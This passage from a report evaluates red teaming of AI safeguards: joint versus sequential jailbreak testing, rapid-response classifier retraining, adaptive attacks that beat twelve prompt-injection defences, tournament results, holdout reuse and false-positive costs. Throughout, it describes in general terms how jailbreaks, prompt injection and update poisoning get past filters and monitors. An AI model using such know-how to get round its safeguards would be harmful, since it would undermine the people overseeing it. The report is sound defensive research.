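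The study can't show how common these problems are, because its sample was small, came from one country and was recruited through personal contacts. Several findings rest on one or two people's recollections. Ren and colleagues also didn't measure whether safeguards improved. They recommend starting red teaming earlier and continuing it throughout development, so they don't treat these problems as a reason to keep the teams apart. But the interviews give good reason to doubt that an arrangement that worked with a government institute would work as well with a junior colleague.

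### Collaboration, access, time or skill?

None of these cases has a comparison group. ChatGPT Agent comes closest, because three outside groups attacked its biological safeguards under different conditions before launch.

| Testers | Access | Time | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Prototypes, internal policies and the monitor's reasoning | Four rounds between May and mid-July | 7 universal attacks |
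| 16 red teamers with relevant PhDs | An early version of the product | Not published | 16 of 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI, a research organisation | Not published | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial vulnerabilities |

Factors other than collaboration may explain the institute's success. It seems to have had the deepest access and the most time, and its staff had expertise in both biology and attacking AI models. It also started with an older system. FAR.AI found no attack that defeated every layer, perhaps because OpenAI had already fixed some of the weaknesses the institute had found.

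Access probably explains much of what the institutes discovered. OpenAI credits non-public tools and information, along with the suspension of bans, for exposing failures that malicious users would find much harder to reach. A company could give the same access to a red team that attacks alone and reports at the end.

The time testers have also affects what they find. CAISI recognized that the two flaws it had found were dangerous only after re-examining them, and Anthropic says that sustained work uncovers more complex vulnerabilities than a single evaluation does. Sequential testing can also run for months, as it does at European banks.

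Collaboration itself played a smaller but still useful role. Regular contact let OpenAI build new test configurations around the institute's findings, and it let both companies send repaired versions back to people who already understood the earlier weakness. This probably made the repairs faster and better targeted, though no published evidence measures by how much.

The companies were also improving their safeguards in other ways. OpenAI tested its biological safeguards for more than 5,000 hours in 2025, apart from its work with the institutes. For GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With Astra, refusals on a set of cyber jailbreaks rose from 59% to 91.5%, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. But if training can improve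 safeguards this much, an improvement that follows a joint exercise may have little to do with the exercise.

A developer could separate these effects with a controlled test. It would make four copies of the same system and randomly assign an equally skilled red team to each. Two teams would get deep access and two would get only what a customer sees. Within each pair, one team would work with a blue team that made repairs throughout, while the other would report at the end to a blue team with the same number of working hours. New attackers, who didn't know which copy was which, would then try to find a universal jailbreak in each repaired copy. The developer would also run the same harmless requests through all four.

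The figures below are invented and show how many hours the new attackers needed.

| | Repairs throughout | Repairs at the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep access | 30 hours | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Customer access | 14 hours | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| Difference | 16 hours | 14 hours | |

In this example, collaboration adds an average of 5 hours and deep access adds 15. Someone who compared only the best-equipped joint exercise with an ordinary sequential test would see a gain of 20 hours (30 − 10) and might credit all of it to collaboration. The developer would need several teams in each group, since one skilled attacker could easily account for a difference of 5 hours.

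Skilled testers are scarce, so few organisations could run the full experiment. A smaller version would give every team deep access and vary only when the repairs happen. It would test only whether it is better to tune safeguards during the attack or afterwards. UK AISI or CAISI could run it with any developer willing to prepare a second copy of its safeguards.

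## Does a quick fix stop attacks it has not seen?

A repair made during an exercise is much more useful if it also stops attacks that none of the participants thought of. The phrase rule in the invented session did poorly against such attacks. Supporters of live tuning expect better repairs to stop them, because a classifier that learns from one example may recognise a whole family of attacks. Critics expect attackers to study the blue team's changes and find ways around them.

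Experiments support both answers. In one study, seeing a single example of each attack let defenders cut the success rate of unseen variants by more than 90%. In another, attackers got past most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time. Whether the attacker or the defender moved last explains much of the apparent contradiction.

### One example, a thousand copies

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from a pessimistic view. Nobody has built a model that resists every jailbreak, so developers should get good at noticing new ones and blocking them quickly. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, tested five ways of doing this. The most successful works as follows:

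1. The defenders catch one successful jailbreak, for example by reviewing the model's answers after it has sent them.
2. They give the jailbreak to a second language model, which summarises the strategy and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests. The researchers call this proliferation, and they generated about 1,000 examples per strategy.
3. They mix these examples with an equal number of harmless requests and train the input classifier on both.
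4. They reset the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses about as many requests as it did before.

The last step makes the result more convincing because most of the improvement had to come from better scores rather than a stricter threshold. Refusals of ordinary requests still rose slightly.

The researchers tried six jailbreak strategies on three language models. For each strategy, they ran new attacks of the same kind and a variant the defenders had not seen. For example, if the original strategy hid a request in one code, the variant used a different code. After the defenders had seen one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the variants.

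Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers trained the classifier on the single example over and over, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across both tests. When they used all the generated examples, about 1.3% succeeded.

Another of the five repairs resembles blocking specific phrases. A language model wrote text patterns that matched the known jailbreaks, and the system blocked any request that matched one of these patterns. With one example per attack strategy, this cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it was much less effective against the variants than the retrained classifier.

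However, the researchers chose all the variants themselves, and no attacker probed the retrained classifier for attacks it still missed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Rapid Poison* that planted examples can corrupt the update. They also report that Anthropic uses the method in its safeguards.

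### Months of real attacks

A single test can't show whether fixes keep working as attacks change. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dating from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

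Weekly retraining reduced misses from 4% to 0.3% at a fixed false positive rate of 0.1%, even though the detector learned from its own labels and nobody labelled new examples by hand. The jailbreaks in circulation apparently changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up. A completely new attack is a greater risk, because the detector may label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

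The most detailed evidence from a live product comes from Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Some of them work for Sangfor Technologies, which sells the filter they studied. When an attack got past the filter, staff confirmed the problem and supplied at least 30 examples. AI agents then wrote about 4,000 training examples and retrained it. Each repair took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand.

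The table shows six of these repairs in the order Sangfor made them. The scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when the filter misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones.

| Threat | Original filter | Just before its own repair | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests disguised in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| False claims about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
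| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Requests disguised as role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised with mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Five repairs against other threats raised the score for mathematical disguises by about 11 points, and the sixth, aimed at those disguises, added another 28. So a repair seems to help a little with other threats and a lot with the one it targets. It also helps against attacks that other people designed using the same technique. Ming and colleagues recreated a published attack for each of the three disguises, without training on any of these attacks, and the final filter scored between 92.4 and 97.1.

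These are the company's own figures, and no attacker in the main experiments studied the repaired filter. The process failed on one of 15 threats in two months, an attack in less widely used languages. The blue team had to take over after two failed attempts.

Someone, or some program, still has to detect the attack. Ming and colleagues compared their filter with the one in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which updates itself when a prompt looks unusual. The AdaptiveGuard filter handled the disguised requests fairly well but scored only 18.8 on false claims about territory, which look like ordinary text. The system in *GuardrailAgent* (2026) regularly searches public collections of jailbreaks, such as every week or month, and chooses among them partly by popularity. This search won't find an attack that its inventor has kept private.

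### When the attacker moves last

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues designed attacks to beat each of twelve published defences, with no tight limit on computing power. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, and several universities and other organisations.

The researchers used three kinds of automated attack. One used the model's internal calculations to guide the attack, another trained a language model to attack by rewarding its successes, and the third kept the most promising attacks and varied them. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

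| Kind of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on collected attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
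| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

Some of these defences had looked excellent in older tests. On a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was 2% against Meta-SecAlign and as low as 1% against the prompt instructions. People were also still better attackers than programs. In a selected group of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

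The attackers had some advantages that an outside attacker wouldn't have. For example, the search program used against the filters received the confidence score after each attempt. A red team in a joint exercise often has that information too, so the results reasonably indicate what such a team could do.

The study shows that low attack success rates on old attacks prove very little. It doesn't show how long a fresh repair would hold, because nobody repaired the twelve defences after the first successful attack and made the attackers start again. *Rapid Response* has the opposite gap, because its attackers didn't adapt to the repairs. Neither study measured how much extra work a repair causes a determined attacker, which is what a blue team would most like to know.

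The researchers disagree less than their results suggest. Chawin Sitawarin worked with both Piet's group and Nasr's, and Nasr's group calls filters "useful—but limited" because they can stop unsophisticated attackers.

Later studies confirm the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of several of the same defences on a small language model. Averaged across the defences, the highest attack success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

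Newer models resist attacks better but are still not safe. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66% with the largest budget. Attackers also did better when they kept a database of strategies from earlier attempts, so they too can learn about a whole family from a few examples.

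### The Nova tournaments

Amazon's Nova AI Challenge comes closer to a real contest because both sides could keep adapting. In the first edition, five university teams built programs to attack AI coding assistants, and five others defended assistants based on the same Amazon model (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*).

In each of three tournaments, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, for a total of 5,000 per tournament. An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. Software looked for the flaws, and cybersecurity experts judged the remaining conversations.

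The defenders could retrain on earlier attacks between tournaments. Refusing everything would have been a poor strategy, because the organisers multiplied each defender's score by its usefulness to the fourth power. An assistant that kept 90% of its original usefulness would lose about a third of its score (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Attackers lost points for repeating themselves. From the second tournament, they got 200 unscored practice conversations with each defender. After that, their programs could adapt only automatically.

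The table adds up the organisers' published results.

| | First tournament | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with help for a cyberattack | 587 | 237 | 178 |
| Conversations with flawed code | 967 | 1,378 | 1,039 |
| Both, as a share of all conversations | 31% | 32% | 24% |
| Best attacker's score | 42.3 | 36.4 | 55.9 |
| Average score of the other four | 26.9 | 29.8 | 17.4 |

The first three rows leave out conversations in which a defender's system failed, including 119 for one team in the third tournament. The attackers' scores include those conversations.

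Most attackers did worse by the end. One team from Lisbon scored 27.83% in the first tournament and 12.29% in the third, according to its own account, *RedTWIZ* (2025). Its score fell even though it had expanded from four attack strategies to seven and added a planner to choose between them.

The best attacker in the third tournament, however, succeeded in 65.5% of its conversations with the defender that finished second. The next best attacker succeeded in 18%, and the other three in 1% or fewer. A developer who had tested this defender against only those three would have thought it almost unbreakable.

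The kinds of attack that succeeded also changed. Help with cyberattacks fell by 70% between the first and third tournaments, while flawed code became slightly more common. Sahai and colleagues think this is mainly because it is hard for a model to tell secure code from code with a subtle flaw. Both sides paid more attention to flawed code as the challenge went on.

The organisers conclude that the assistants became consistently safer as they learned to resist attacks like those they had already faced. This slightly overstates the results, since the attacks' overall success rate rose slightly in the second tournament, when the attackers got their practice sessions. The contest also had no unrepaired assistant left for comparison, so the later drop could partly reflect changes in the attacks. Still, the results suggest that repairs between rounds can defeat most known opponents, though one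 with a better idea could still succeed.

The organisers recommended holding tournaments more often, partly because team rankings had fluctuated so much. The second edition had six rounds scheduled from March to August 2026 and a final in September, according to Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge*. A longer series should make it easier to tell lasting improvement from a few lucky match-ups.

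### Which repairs carry over furthest?

None of these studies tests all the usual repairs against the same adaptive attacker, so the ranking below combines measurements with argument. It starts with the repair that will probably generalize least to new attacks.

| Repair | What it is likely to stop | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked phrase | The attack on show and close copies | Measured on familiar attacks and prepared variants |
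| Lower threshold | Attacks of any kind that scored just below the old threshold | Argued |
| New classifier data | Most attacks that use the same technique, but few others | Measured, without an adaptive attacker |
| Retrained model | Anything from a few known attacks to several families, depending on the training | Measured, with mixed results |
| Changed permissions or architecture | Any wording, if the attack needs the action that the change prevents | Mostly argued |

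The threshold is hard to place in the order, because lowering it can stop attacks regardless of technique, but not those with the lowest scores. An attacker who can see the scores can also adjust an attack until it scores below the new threshold. Many of the injections that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' study looked so ordinary that catching them would have meant blocking many more harmless requests.

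Retraining the model itself isn't reliably better than retraining a classifier. Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers both trained the model, and adaptive attackers beat them almost every time. Nasr and colleagues argue, from experience with image recognition, that training works better when the attacks keep improving during it, which fits the earlier results on training attacker and defender together. The work on *Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* suggests that training also fails when its examples cover too few strategies. Relying on proliferation alone is therefore risky, because it can produce many examples of the same strategy.

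The table lists permissions last because changing them should work against the widest range of new attacks. Withdrawing the mail permission in the invented session didn't depend on the fraudster's wording, so it should also stop injections nobody has written yet. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) makes a related argument for relying on facts that attackers can't easily alter, such as where a piece of text came from.

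In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a program attacked nine defensive set-ups more than 20,000 times, changing its methods as it learned. It eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was ordinary software that checked each answer before the user saw it, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But the task was to protect secrets that the researchers had planted, and software can search an answer for a known password much more easily than it can recognise dangerous advice.

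Broader defences such as CaMeL and Progent are meant to control what an agent may do, regardless of what the model has read. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), nobody yet knows whether such defences would hold against a strong attacker who knows their rules. The paper proposes a test that includes attempts to trick the user into approving a harmful action, which a permission system may then allow.

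Restricting permissions also does little to stop harmful text. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison may not use any tools, so developers have no permission to withdraw. They then have to rely on filters and training, or change how the safeguards work together, as Anthropic did after an outside team found a universal jailbreak.

### When a patch is worth making anyway

Many people who use a jailbreak copied it from someone else. Some of Piet and colleagues' examples came from a website where users uploaded jailbreaks and voted for the ones that worked. A patch against a popular jailbreak can stop all those copies, even if the jailbreak's inventor quickly finds a way around it.

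Against a persistent attacker, the benefit of a quick fix depends on how fast each side works. Suppose the blue team needs *P* hours to patch each new attack and the attacker then needs *E* hours to find the next one. Over many rounds, the system is open to attack for *P*/(*P* + *E*) of the time.

The table's patch times, 20 hours for an automated patch and 65 for a manual one, are the midpoints of Ming and colleagues' ranges. The attack time in the first row matches the six hours of expert time that UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but the other attack times are invented.

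| Time the attacker needs | Open time with a 20-hour patch | Open time with a 65-hour patch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77% | 92% |
| 1 week | 11% | 28% |
| 30 days | 3% | 8% |

The calculation assumes that the blue team notices each attack immediately and that each patch works, so the real figures would be worse. Faster patching still clearly helps against slower attackers, but it makes much less difference against experts unless the blue team can patch in minutes or make the next attack harder to find.

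Limiting attempts can help with the second of these. Gemini 4 Argon resisted many more attacks when the attacker had only 150 queries, so a patch should work better if the developer also bans accounts that keep triggering alerts. An attacker who has to open a new account every few dozen attempts will take longer to get around the next patch.

Peng and colleagues recommend rapid response mainly where each success does little harm, or where an attacker needs many answers to achieve anything serious, because the blue team then has time to close the gap before the damage adds up. If a single success could be disastrous, being open 3% of the time is still far too much. If the office assistant could also pay invoices, for example, the blue team should patch the filter that afternoon and switch off payments until the developers have built a safer way to approve them.

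## Can a joint exercise still measure how safe a system is?

The sponsor of a joint exercise will want a number at the end, and the obvious one is the attack success rate in the last retest. That rate was 5% in the invented session, but the held-out attacks succeeded six times as often.

A joint exercise can still produce a usable measurement of safety, but only from attacks that were not used to tune the controls, preferably run by people who did not take part in the tuning.

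### Why a reused test flatters the defence

Machine learning researchers normally split their data at random, build a model on one part and check it on the other, called the holdout. The check works because nobody used the holdout to choose the model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how the check becomes unreliable when people look at the result, change something and test on the same data again.

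This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose 3 of the 40 tuning pages happen to contain the word "kindly", which fraudsters use no more often than anyone else. The blue team tries blocking the word, sees three more attacks fail and keeps the change. After a dozen such changes, the rule fits many coincidences in those 40 pages, and each change has lowered the measured success rate without making new attacks harder.

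Held-out attacks become less useful as a test in the same way, but more slowly. Each time the coordinator reports a held-out result and the blue team acts on it, some information about those attacks leaks into the defence. Dwork and colleagues bound the resulting error by counting the possible sets of answers the team could have received. If there were *N* such sets, the chance that the next result is badly wrong is at most *N* times what it would be with a fresh set of held-out attacks.

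If a defence is chosen without using a held-out set of 700 independent attacks, testing it on that set has at most a one-in-a-million chance of understating the attack success rate by 10 percentage points or more. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound.

| What the blue team has heard so far | Possible answers | Highest possible chance of such an error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.0001% |
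| Ten verdicts of "pass" or "fail" | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 0.1% |
| Two exact counts of successful attacks | 701² ≈ 491,000 | 49% |
| Three exact counts | 701³ ≈ 344 million | No useful limit |

These are worst cases, and an honest team would usually do far better. Still, a verdict gives away much less than a score.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, uses this fact. It compares the result on the tuning data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it confirms only that; if they differ, it gives a figure with random noise added. The method can answer a huge number of questions, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that a holdout of a given size allows only a limited number of bad guesses. With 40 attacks, the mathematical guarantee means little, but the coordinator could still borrow the idea by telling the blue team only that its 5% doesn't hold up on new pages. That would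 be enough to show that the phrases were too specific.

The problem also arises in real exercises. OpenAI used the same UK AISI jailbreaks to tune and to test its monitors, so even if it had published a large improvement on them, that would have been little evidence of how the monitors would handle the next jailbreak.

### How much 40 attacks can prove

Luck can also distort the success rate measured in a small test. A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well, assuming the attacks are independent random draws from those the system will face.

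| Test in the invented session | Attacks that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Retest on tuning variants | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0.6% to 17% |
| Held-out variants | 12 of 40 (30%) | 17% to 47% |

The sponsor's limit was 4 in 40, or 10%. The whole held-out interval lies above that, so the system owner had good reason to reject the rule. The gap between the two tests is also unlikely to be luck. If the rule worked equally well on both groups, a gap this large would appear only about 0.6% of the time.

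The retest interval is the more likely of the two to mislead, because it looks like a sensible allowance for error. It accounts only for sampling variation, not for the tuning, which is why the held-out rate of 30% falls well outside it.

The sponsor's limit was too generous. A rule that let 4 of the 40 held-out attacks through would have met it, even though the confidence interval for that result runs from about 3% to 24%. The red team would need to run 29 independent attacks with no successes to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 10%, and 299 to be 95% confident that it is below 1%.

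But variants of one attack are not independent. They share an author, a trick and often most of their wording, so a rule that catches one will probably catch the others. Suppose the 40 held-out variants are eight templates, each reworded five times, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then 40 divided by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, or about 13 independent attacks. The interval around 30% widens to roughly 9% to 61%, which just includes the sponsor's 10%. Rejecting the rule would still be sensible, but the evidence is weaker than 40 independent attacks would provide.

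Running the same variants more often doesn't help with this. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) gives an extreme example from Picus data. Companies' defences blocked one password-stealing tool 94% of the time when it used its best-known method, but only 17% and 3% of the time when it used two less familiar ones. Picus sells this kind of testing and has an interest in alarming results. But a company that tested only the best-known method, however many times, would have had a precise figure for that method without learning how well its defences blocked the other two.

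### Testers who know more than an attacker would

Joint exercises can also make a system look worse than it is. A red team that sees the classifier's scores and the monitor's reasoning, and can't be banned, will discover weaknesses that few outsiders would find. OpenAI has made this point about UK AISI's testers, and it is fair, although it also serves the company's interests.

The effect of bans is the easiest part to quantify. Suppose an attacker needs 60 failed attempts to find a way through, and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker with one account has about a 5% chance of lasting that long (0.95⁶⁰), whereas a tester who can't be banned always succeeds. But an attacker who can open new accounts can build on what they have already learned, and will lose three accounts on average before succeeding. How much bans protect the system therefore depends largely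 on how hard it is to open another account.

There is no reason to expect this bias to cancel the flattering effect of tuning, and nobody knows the size of either in a typical exercise.

The coordinator can at least keep tuning separate from measurement. During the exercise, the monitor should keep counting the alerts and bans the red team would have triggered, even with enforcement off. Afterwards, someone without access to the monitor's scores can try to develop similar attacks with enforcement on. Replaying a finished attack isn't enough, because most alerts come from the failed attempts made while developing it.

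Real attackers can get some of the same access that testers have in a joint exercise. If a company relies on a classifier that anyone can download, such as Llama Guard, attackers can run their own copy and read the scores. Where a single successful attack would be disastrous, it is safer to plan around the result from well-informed testers, because insiders leak information and some attackers are patient enough to work it out themselves.

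### How MITRE labels a tuned result

Computer security already has a public test that allows tuning and records it. MITRE, the American non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, also maintains ATT&CK, an older catalogue of methods for attacking ordinary computer systems. Since 2018 it has run the ATT&CK Evaluations, in which its staff imitate a known group of attackers step by step against products that security vendors volunteer. MITRE (2025) calls this a "purple-teaming approach".

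Vendors learn months in advance which group MITRE will imitate, according to *EDR und XDR*, a guide to the tests from the German trade magazine IT-Administrator. But the programme's technical lead, Lex Crumpton, says in Dark Reading's *MITRE's Latest ATT&CK Simulations Tackle Cloud Defenses* that MITRE doesn't tell them which techniques it will choose.

For each step of the attack, MITRE records how much the product detected. The scale runs from no detection, through a bare log entry, to an alert that describes what the attacker is doing and why. Vendors may change their product's configuration during the test. If a detection appears only after such a change, MITRE publishes it with the label "configuration change". *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024), by Palo Alto Networks, one of the vendors, says that these detections came from an optional fourth day, when vendors could repeat steps to try for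 a better result. Palo Alto advises buyers not to judge a product by them, since a real security team doesn't get a second try at the same attack.

IT-Administrator describes the same labelling in its account of the rules after the 2025 round, the latest with published results. The rules may change again. In Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE invites vendors and users to help shape the 2026 round's design and metrics.

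IT-Administrator argues that a detection with this label shows that the vendor can adjust the product to catch an attack the vendor already knows about, which is not what buyers usually want to know. The magazine therefore counted the 2025 results again, leaving out those detections and including only alerts that identified the attacker's aim or method. Three of the eleven products caught 89 or 90 of the 90 steps, with no false alarms. The median product caught 33, and the weakest caught 10.

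Labels help only if people read them. In *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) examined CrowdStrike's claim to have detected 100% of the 20 steps in an earlier round. Those steps contained 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 entirely and raised no alarm for 88 of the rest.

An AI exercise could copy the label with almost no extra work. In the invented session, the original controls stopped 10 of the 40 tuning variants, the blue team's new rule stopped another 28, and 2 got through. A report that gave those three numbers would be harder to misread than one that gave only a 95% success rate for the defence.

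A joint exercise could also include harmless decoy activities, as MITRE's tests do. In 2024, MITRE used 20 in its detection test and 30 in its protection test, so vendors could not do well simply by turning up the sensitivity. In a well-run AI exercise, the regression set already serves this purpose.

MITRE's procedure has a gap that AI teams shouldn't copy. When a vendor changes its product and repeats a step, it faces the same attack it just adjusted the product to catch. AI teams should add a label to their records for attacks that the changed control stopped and the blue team had never seen.

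### What the red team was told

The result also depends on the red team's instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length and how precisely they defined harm. The researchers then tested some of these differences with simulated attackers.

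The researchers took five sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI had given to human red teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. For each version, the same attacking model wrote 100 prompts and refined them against each of five target models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

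| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Names a broad area of harm | 18.3% |
| Names a narrower area | 16.1% |
| Names one specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

Some effects are larger than the averages suggest. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the instructions named a more specific danger. The researchers suggest that explicitly mentioning a severe harm triggers the model's refusals. They found the same overall patterns when they used a leading commercial model as the attacker and when they used it as the target.

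The figures for examples and definitions are the least certain. Some of the five original texts had them and others didn't, so something else about those texts could explain the difference. Also, no people took part, and a human red teamer may ignore a clumsy briefing that a program would follow exactly.

This experiment bears only indirectly on attackers whom the defenders have briefed. Feffer and colleagues changed the wording of the task, but they didn't test whether it mattered who wrote it, and they didn't give the attackers inside knowledge of the controls. A blue team's briefing might steer attackers towards weaknesses the team already has in mind, as some of Ren and colleagues' interviewees feared, but this experiment can't confirm that.

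A before-and-after comparison can easily go wrong if the briefing changes between tests. If the first briefing had examples and the second didn't, the attack success rate could fall by about a third (from 21.7% to 14.4%) with no change to the defences. The teams should use the same briefing for both tests and publish it with the result. If the text would help attackers, the teams can describe its main features instead.

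### A final test by other people

The usual remedy is a separate test at the end. The developers freeze the version they intend to release, then have it attacked by testers who took no part in the tuning. They bring their own attacks and can change them as they learn. The testers should have an agreed briefing and a fixed number of hours, and at least some of them should have only the access of an ordinary customer. If the system relies on analysts noticing alerts, part of the test should be covert.

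Such a test answers the sponsor's original question, but it takes a lot of expert time. Supporting a claim that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed requires 299 independent attacks without a success. If an expert needs an hour to devise each one, that is more than seven weeks' work for one person, and if any attack succeeds, supporting the same claim requires more attacks.

A percentage isn't much use for universal jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one. The testers could instead report how long they took to find it. UK AISI, for example, took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5, and a second team with similar skills and access could have shown whether finding one took longer after OpenAI's repairs.

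When a system fails its final test, the blue team needs the details to repair the weakness, but the next final test will then need new attacks and ideally new testers. Withholding the details would preserve the test but leave the weakness open, which would be absurd for anything serious. A developer should therefore plan for more than one final test. A hidden collection of prompts is a cheaper but only partial substitute, because a fixed collection can't adapt to a defence as a person can. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that NIST will grade models on exclusive data in selected areas.

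The result also goes out of date. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SE Labs, a British testing company, began attacking security products in July 2026 for a new programme called PIVOT and expects to publish the results in January 2027. Outside analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence, which is a good safeguard against the tester's mistakes. But SE Labs shows vendors their results early so that they can fix gaps, and some products will presumably have changed by January. An AI developer could easily replace its model in that time.

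Finally, a hard test works only if companies agree to take part. MITRE's evaluations had 30 vendors in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks publicly withdrew from the 2025 round. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told Poireault's magazine that his team tries to make the test harder every year and sometimes doesn't "get the balance quite right". UK AISI and CAISI also depend on developers' agreement, so they too could lose participants if their tests become too embarrassing.

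## What quick changes cost ordinary users and other defences

In the invented session, the phrase rule wrongly blocked 65 of 10,000 harmless requests, up from 20 under the old controls. On a public assistant that handles 10 million harmless requests a day, the same rise from 0.2% to 0.65% would wrongly block another 45,000 every day.

Suppose 100 attacks of this kind also arrive that day. The rule let 30% of the held-out variants through, so it would catch about 70. It would also flag 65,000 harmless requests, so about one flag in 930 would be a real attack. The old controls would have caught about 25 attacks and blocked 20,000 harmless requests. The new rule would therefore stop 45 more attacks and block 1,000 more harmless requests for each one. A company might accept that to protect its customers' bank details, but probably not to stop a few rude emails.

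The ratio is poor mainly because attacks are rare. Even if a rule caught all 100 attacks, only one flag in 651 would be correct. For one flag in ten to be a real attack, the blue team would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.006%, roughly a hundredth of its new level.

At two minutes per flag, checking every flag takes about 270 people working eight-hour days, up from 83 before the change. Each reviewer would see a real attack about once every four days. A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 99.9% of the time, so reviewers may fall into the habit of doing that.

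If each user makes ten requests a day and the mistakes fall at random, a user's chance of at least one wrongful block over 20 working days rises from 33% to 73%. In practice the mistakes would cluster. Someone who asks for a summary of the same newsletter every morning might be blocked every morning, while a colleague who never reads newsletters notices nothing.

### Anthropic's classifiers, from 44% to 0.05%

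There is an unusually full public record of Anthropic's work on both kinds of error in its Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers are named after a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content. A language model turns this list into example requests and answers, which Anthropic uses to train the classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version, a prototype guarding against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, that was far too cautious and refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would answer ten forbidden questions, and 183 active participants failed to find one in more than 3,000 hours. That is a strong result, but a service that refused nearly half its traffic would soon lose most of its users.

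For the revised version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongly blocked requests within fixed limits. In automated tests, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to rule out chance.

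The drop from 44% to 0.38 percentage points overstates the progress, because the revised classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the original, wider set of topics, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, still far below 44%.

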